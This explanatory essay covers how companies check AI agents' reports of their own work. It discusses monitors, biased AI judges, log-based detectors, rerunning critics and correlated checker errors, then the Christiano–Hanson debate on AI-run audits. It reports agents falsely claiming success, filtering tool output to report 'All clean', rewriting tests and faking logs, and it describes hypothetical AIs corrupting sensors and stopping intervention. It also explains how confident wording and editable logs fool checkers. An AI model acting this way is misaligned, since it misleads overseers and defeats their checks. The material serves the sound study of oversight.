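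Anthropic calls the index a prototype and stresses that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work the index measures. The index measures only how much of the work Claude does, not how good it is, so it would rise if Claude led more research each month, even if that research became less useful.

The same release included figures on how Anthropic watches its agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Software picks about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, for people to review. The share of blocked decisions can't show how many harmful actions the monitor allowed, or how often the agents misreported harmless ones.

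Anthropic could test the index by asking people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They would need to look at the work and talk to the staff involved, because if they read only the agents' summaries, they could make the same errors as Claude. Outsiders may soon be able to do this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several other organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

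## AI systems as checkers of AI reports

People have time to examine only a small sample of what AI agents do. A second AI model can check every report with some extra computing, but whether it gives the company outside evidence depends on what information it has access to.

If a checker sees only the report, its verdict depends only on the report and the checker's prior information, so the verdict adds no information about the agent's work by Holmström's test. The checker may still save a manager time, for example by flagging contradictory figures. A checker that also reads the execution log or reruns the work can use evidence that the report's author couldn't alter. Its verdict is then no more independent than that evidence.

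### Judges that trust a confident ending

A checker may not use the extra evidence it is given. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five AI judges on simulated customer-service work. An agent might, for example, falsely tell a customer that it had paid a refund when the database showed none. Advani measured how often a judge would find a false claim of success more suspicious than a true one. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A judge that also received the full specification of the task did no better.

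In most tests, the judges could read the whole conversation and the agent's tool output. They still rated failed runs as more complete when the agent confidently announced success than when it admitted failure. Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58 to 64 per cent.

A simple program that counted words and phrases, trained on labelled examples, scored about 83 per cent. If people could review a tenth of the runs, the program would find 72 per cent of the false claims, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms, and it did much worse on a type of customer service that it hadn't been trained on. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed 20 to 25 per cent of verdicts for both the program and the judges. The judges were older models, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

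Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar bias when they compared their AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a human reader on 99 claims by coding agents. The human found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the judge accepted 37 of those. It rejected only 7 of the 36 claims that the human accepted. This judge had also seen entries from the log. Because most of its errors favoured the agent, they wouldn't cancel out over many reports.

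### Comparing each claim with the log

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, shows that a more careful procedure can help. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the session records, and gives its reasons and evidence. It looks for four kinds of error: misdescribed observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

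| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the two F1 scores, so FaithDetector's 93 per cent is not the share of unfaithful claims it caught. The scores imply that the test contained about 480 unfaithful claims, of which FaithDetector missed roughly 60 and the plain request roughly 195.

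In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the plain request didn't. Since both methods used the same model, the improvement came from the procedure. The test can't show whether the list of error types helped or whether having the model judge claims one at a time was enough.

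The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, all from public software projects. Yang and colleagues left out claims that couldn't be checked against the surviving records, so the score applies only to claims that could. The human annotators worked from the same records as FaithDetector, so if a record misled both, the test counted the detector's mistake as correct.

None of the agents had trained against FaithDetector either. Yang and colleagues warn that if developers use an imperfect detector as a training reward, agents may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions more accurate.

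### Checkers that rerun the work

A checker can avoid some of these problems by testing the result directly. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a separate critic model access to the isolated computer where a coding agent had worked. The critic could run its own tests but had no permission to change the agent's work. It sent its findings to the agent, which could make repairs.

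Across seven coding models, adding a critic raised the share of tasks solved on the benchmark Terminal-Bench by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average, depending on the critic's instructions, and increased the total cost by 13 to 25 per cent. Rejecting the agent's first claim to have finished and telling it to continue raised the share by only 2.1 to 6.0 points and increased the cost by 60 to 76 per cent. These figures measure repaired work, not how many false reports the critics caught.

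Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the critic planned its checks from the task alone or from both the task and the agent's claims. Planning from the task alone gave slightly better results on Terminal-Bench, but on a second set of coding tasks it helped in one comparison and hurt in another. A critic may therefore not need to ignore the agent's report, as long as it runs its own tests.

Checkers can also inspect a computer after an agent has used it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other AI judges approved the run, but a checker that looked at the stored files rejected it. In another case, the agent had succeeded, but the evidence was only in an app's database, and both of the other judges marked the run as a failure. A checker that works from a recording can't inspect these files unless somebody saved them.

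Rerunning the work has limits too. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that checks agent-written research papers by running the accompanying code. If the code calculates the wrong quantity, rerunning it may reproduce the paper's number exactly. The system also needs the original data and stops when its computing budget runs out.

### What a second opinion is worth

A company might use two checkers in the hope that one will notice what the other misses. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of false reports. If their misses are independent, both miss the same report 4 per cent of the time. If the misses have correlation ρ and each checker misses a share p, both miss

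p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 16.8 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | False reports that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | 74% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |

The three middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The AI judges in that study chose the better of two answers, so correlations may differ when judges look for false reports. Ten judges, built from five freely available models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. Their votes carried about as much statistical information as those of 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

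Using leading models from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. The errors of leading models were much less correlated with those of freely available models (0.07).

A weaker checker can therefore be the better second choice. If the first checker misses 20 per cent of false reports and an independent one misses 40 per cent, 8 per cent get past both, about half as many as with the two strong checkers in the bottom row. This assumes that the company investigates any report that either checker flags, which also means more false alarms. In a majority vote, the weaker models' mistakes can outweigh the benefit of their independence. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed group of eleven.

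In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. A model acting as judge therefore accepts many wrong answers because it would have given them too. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. But after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often in this comparison. More accurate models agreed more often, whichever company had made them.

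Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. This might explain these shared errors, but neither study establishes the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons.

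A model may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so the bias seems to come from a preference for the kind of answer the judge writes rather than from recognising its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, found no detectable preference for a model's own text, but did find that models shared a preference for model-written text. A company could address the first bias by using a different model as checker, but that wouldn't remove a shared preference.

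Checkers can also fail together because they use the same evidence. Two unrelated models that read the same doctored log will probably both approve the report. If the company can make only one improvement, giving the second checker different evidence may help more than choosing a different model.

### Paying for a closer look

Rerunning every job is expensive, so a company may want to start with a cheap check and pay for a closer one only if the first result justifies it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is worthwhile. In the paper's setup, a customer pays an AI provider that may secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants. The contract sets out which first results lead to a closer check and how much the provider earns after each outcome.

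In one case study, the customer first saw the length of an answer and could then have a person compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. Assuming each good answer was worth $2, the customer gained 14 per cent more than under the best contract that did not allow choosing which answers to inspect based on their length.

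Whether to look closer at work that first scored well or work that scored badly can depend on the price of further tests. In a second case study, the customer first ran two tests on a coding model's work and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer inspect work that had passed both. At higher prices, the customer inspected work that had failed both, and at still higher prices, never inspected. Good models presumably pass both tests more often than they fail both, so inspecting successes means paying for more inspections.

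Checking claims of success is especially useful when agents report on their own work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other agents. The records contradicted nine of their final reports, all of them claims of completion, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

Saig and colleagues assume that the provider can't forge the first signal. When agents report on themselves, a company could get that signal from a checker that reads the log. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are false, and the checker costs 1 per report and flags 80 per cent of the false reports and 5 per cent of the honest ones. A rerun costs 50 and is always right.

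| Policy | Cost | False reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 50,000 | 0 |
| Rerun the 200 flagged reports | 11,000 | 40 |
| Also rerun 40 of the others at random | 13,000 | About 38 |

With these illustrative numbers, the random reruns catch only about two more false reports, but they let the company estimate how many the checker misses. Without them, if the checker flagged few reports, the company couldn't tell whether few were false or the checker was missing most of the false ones.

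In theory, a customer could cut the cost of random inspection almost to nothing by inspecting less often and paying more for good work, such as inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 instead of inspecting one in ten and paying 10. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because no real customer can promise unlimited payments and even slightly cautious providers would refuse them. They suggest that inspection should only be able to reduce a provider's pay, for example when it uncovers a bug.

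### What keeps a log exogenous

A checker that reads the log can't be more reliable than the log. The agent doesn't write the log, but it may be able to edit it afterwards. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their log in a simple file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the surrounding software have permission to write to the log, and that nobody be able to change old entries.

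Many systems add a code to each log entry, calculated from the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that this protects only the entries that exist. If an action was never logged, the codes still match. To find missing actions, someone has to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

Zhao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The mail server shows the email was sent, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, an auditor would need a complete list of outgoing emails and an approval for each.

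Log entries can go missing without anyone hiding them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66 per cent of its entries when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. A checker that treated every missing entry as proof of a false report would accuse many honest agents. Recording everything is also risky, since a complete log may contain personal data and attract thieves, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes.

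An agent can also influence what goes into a log that it can't edit. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a program to check its code for faults but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line mentioned no faults, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The log correctly recorded the command's output, but the agent had chosen the command. To avoid this, the company could run the program itself and store the full output.

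The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company that buys an AI agent would have to agree with the supplier on those records before it needs them.

Even a perfect log can't settle some claims. It can show that a person clicked "approve", but not whether she understood what she was approving. If an agent advises a company to enter a new market, the log can show which sources the agent read and whether it added up the costs correctly. The log can't show whether the strategy was wise, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had stayed out.

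A second model can assess the strategy, but its assessment is another forecast. The eventual result is real evidence, but a single result is weak evidence. Suppose wise strategies succeed 60 per cent of the time and unwise ones 40 per cent, and the company initially considers its strategy equally likely to be wise or unwise. After one success, it should put the chance that the strategy was wise at only 60 per cent.

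## The dispute over organisations in which AI writes every report

A company that can't judge an AI agent's strategy in advance can wait for the results, as long as someone other than the agent can observe them. Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson disagree about how much people would lose if AI systems also built the sensors, kept the accounts and ran the audits. Their exchange began in 2019, before companies had language-model agents to learn from.

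### Christiano's case

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A system can learn to persuade Bob by trying thousands of messages and seeing which ones change his vote. It can't learn to help him decide by the same trial and error, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well. Christiano draws a similar contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing her control over resources.

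Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so he expects people to run more and more of society by them. At first this works. Later, a police force may find it easier to suppress complaints than to prevent crime, and an investor's advisers may find it easier to convince her that her money did good than to use it well. People correct the measures for a while, but once the systems become too complex for them, they have to leave the corrections to AI as well, and that AI pursues another measurable goal.

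Christiano adds that some systems may seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because good scores lead people to trust it with more work. He doesn't know how often training would produce one. But he argues that people can find and remove these systems only while they understand more than the systems do. After that, people would need AI overseers, which developers would train under the same pressures.

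His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) mostly leaves out such hidden ambitions. Each system only seeks results that people will approve of. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that bring in no revenue. People respond sensibly by heavily penalising any fraud they discover, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on the others.

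Large penalties could also make the remaining fraud harder to detect. If a fraud gains an agent 100 and the penalty is 10,000, it is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 1 per cent. Such a penalty may prevent much fraud, but any that is still worthwhile is almost impossible to find. If discoveries become rare, people can't tell whether the agents have become more honest or better at hiding fraud.

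In Christiano's story, machines go on to build most of the sensors and communication links. People who take a factory apart can't work out what its machinery is for. Some AI auditors say there is no problem, while others, trained to be sceptical, always warn of a danger they can't demonstrate. Eventually the systems corrupt the sensors, replace the incoming data with good news and stop anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

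Christiano didn't offer the story as a forecast. He said that its technical problem was harder, its society more competent and its outcome worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The story also assumes about three years of very rapid change. He would find it much less frightening if the change were slower, because people would have more time to solve the problem.

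### A vault with one camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simple example, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of equipment that the owner doesn't know how to operate. The system predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. A plan that stops a thief and a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can produce identical footage, so people would give both the same rating.

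The owner could install cameras that watch each other, or send an inspector. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself, so the owner mistakes an authored signal for an exogenous one.

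They would rather question the system. If it correctly predicts the footage after a swap, it must have represented the swap somehow, so the owner could train it to say what is in the room. But she can check its answers only in cases simple enough for her to understand. In all of those cases, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that says whatever she would believe, and the two differ only when something has fooled her.

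Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels of programs as correct or faulty. It might learn to recognise faults or to predict what the engineer would say. Both kinds of model score perfectly until a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training doesn't favour one agent over another that performs equally well, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer, even if every label was right. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, because every agent that earns the highest possible score then gives the engineer's answer instead of its own.

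The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Real training may happen to favour honest models over equally successful dishonest ones. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour, so a developer who could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings might avoid the problem. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that many promising approaches remained unexplored.

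### Hanson's reply from economics

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats Christiano's fear as a claim about agency rents, the extra earnings an agent can get because its principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and agency losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent's work could be worth 100 and the principal loses 20 of that, she keeps 80. With an agent twice as capable, she might lose 40 out of a possible 200 and keep 160. More capable agents make her worse off only if the losses grow by more than the value does.

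Hanson knows of no support for such an outcome in the large literature on agency. Its models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents in them tend to be modest. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can coordinate easily, but they haven't found that smarter agents alone make them worse. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing less capable advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to show why.

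He also objected to working on the problem so early. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that people learn to control new kinds of organisation best from experience with real ones. He suggested that, until those exist, people work on controlling existing ventures better, for example with decision markets, where traders bet on the outcome of each option. Companies now have AI agents to learn from, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2019.

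In the comments on Hanson's post, Christiano replied that the standard models assume a perfectly rational principal as well as a perfectly rational agent. He expected similar losses when a principal can't follow an agent's reasoning as when the principal lacks the agent's information, because the two positions are much the same. He also said that the young monarch is worse off when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because the child has to hand over more and more decisions to keep up, even though each handover may be sensible.

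Hanson answered that only certain information causes agency problems, such as information about an agent's effort and ability, and that smarter agents don't obviously have more of it to hide. He added that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that agents in these models don't earn huge extra rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson gave literature searches and three papers. The commenter replied that in all three the principal was at least as rational as the agent.

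### What the economic models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this literature in 2020 and consulted several economists. They searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. If a model gives the agent no way to deceive the camera, the vault's owner can't use it to estimate how much she would lose from such a deception.

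The models of falsified reports depend heavily on the same assumption. A principal who knows that forging is free can stop paying for reports, but one who misjudges the cost can lose without limit. Hanson's claim that losses are modest is therefore most convincing for principals who understand what their agents can do.

Economists have built a few models with principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options. The economists Carlier and Davidson consulted thought such models taught little, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which economists still find useful. He argued that real principals are often unaware of things, so people who think this matters for AI should build the models.

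Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't require enormous rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and end up with more influence over the future than people have. The worst harm would come from what the systems then did with that influence. If an employee saves part of her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the harm is immense, but an economist wouldn't count it as an agency rent. Evidence that rents are usually modest therefore doesn't refute Christiano's scenario, but it doesn't make the violent ending more likely either. The rents might also be small, since AI systems are easy to copy and would compete with one another.

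The researcher Ben Garfinkel offered a historical argument against Christiano. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have relied on more and more measures and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that imperfect measures needn't lead to disaster, but weaker evidence about AI, because throughout that period people produced the measures and could usually understand how others had met them.

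### Evidence the agents can't reach

Hanson's case is much stronger if people keep some evidence that the agents can't alter. A company could test whether this is possible by, for example, secretly removing a known quantity of goods from a warehouse, then comparing the agents' stock reports with a count by people using equipment that the agents have never controlled. The results would favour Hanson if such counts keep revealing the missing goods as the agents become more capable, and Christiano if the agents manage to change counts that the company thought were out of their reach.

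Planting the losses is important because a count that matches the reports could mean either that nothing is missing or that the agents have altered both the count and the reports. Existing experiments provide some support for each side. Coding agents have rewritten their tests and faked records of their actions, but those that cheated mainly by rewriting tests cheated much less when they could read the tests but not change them.

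### Harm that the evidence doesn't cover

People may also keep reliable evidence about the wrong things. A genuine bank balance shows an investor how much money she has, but not whether her donations helped anyone.

Suppose an AI system runs a police force and complaints fall by half. Researchers could check whether crime has also fallen by interviewing a random sample of residents in person about crimes they had suffered. If the survey also finds half as many victims, complaints have tracked crime, as Hanson would hope. If the number of victims has barely changed, the system has probably made complaining harder or less worthwhile, as Christiano fears.

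No similar survey can show whether an AI adviser helped Bob vote wisely. Researchers could ask him years later whether he regretted his vote, but by then the same adviser might have shaped his opinion of that vote. Neither side can name an observation that would soon settle the dispute for goals like this.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Releasing money in stages limits a company's loss to what it spends before it learns the truth, if the company can then stop. The limit is less reassuring if the agents' responsibilities grow in the meantime. During a six-month delay, the amount of money and equipment they control grows by 41 per cent if it doubles every year, and 64-fold if it doubles every month.

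Companies could record how long each false report goes undetected and compare this with how quickly they hand over new work to the agents. They could also switch the agents off for a week to see whether staff can manage without them. Short delays and successful trials would support Hanson's view. Longer delays over time, or trials cancelled because companies could no longer operate without the agents, would support Christiano's. In Christiano's story, people could still shut everything down for a time, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

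A series of small failures is harder to interpret. Hanson would expect people to learn from them. Christiano also expects small failures, but warns that if people fix them well, there may be no medium-sized ones before a disaster. A year without serious failures is therefore consistent with both views.

### Rival agents as informers

A second financial adviser has a reason to expose the first adviser's Ponzi scheme, since doing so might win the client's business. This kind of competition supports Hanson's optimism, but he also lists easy coordination between agents as something that makes agency harder. If a company's agents are copies of one model, or its AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes, fewer of its AIs are real rivals to one another than it appears.

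Rivals also have to be believable. Suppose that one factory in a hundred is secretly making weapons, and that a sceptical AI auditor flags all of those factories and 95 per cent of the harmless ones. An alarm then increases the chance that a factory is making weapons from 1 per cent to only 1.05 per cent. People would be right to ignore the alarms, as they learn to do in Christiano's story.

An auditor is more useful if it can point to something a person can check, such as a payment that doesn't appear in the bank's own records. Experimenters could plant frauds in the work of one group of agents and reward a second group for each fraud it proves to a human inspector, while making the work steadily harder for the inspector to follow. Hanson's view would gain support if the second group kept proving frauds, and Christiano's would gain support if it colluded with the first group or made accusations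 the inspector couldn't check.

The answer may depend on the kind of work. A false payment can take months to find among millions of entries but only minutes to confirm with the bank. If two AI advisers disagree about whether a merger will pay off in ten years, an inspector has no comparable record to check.
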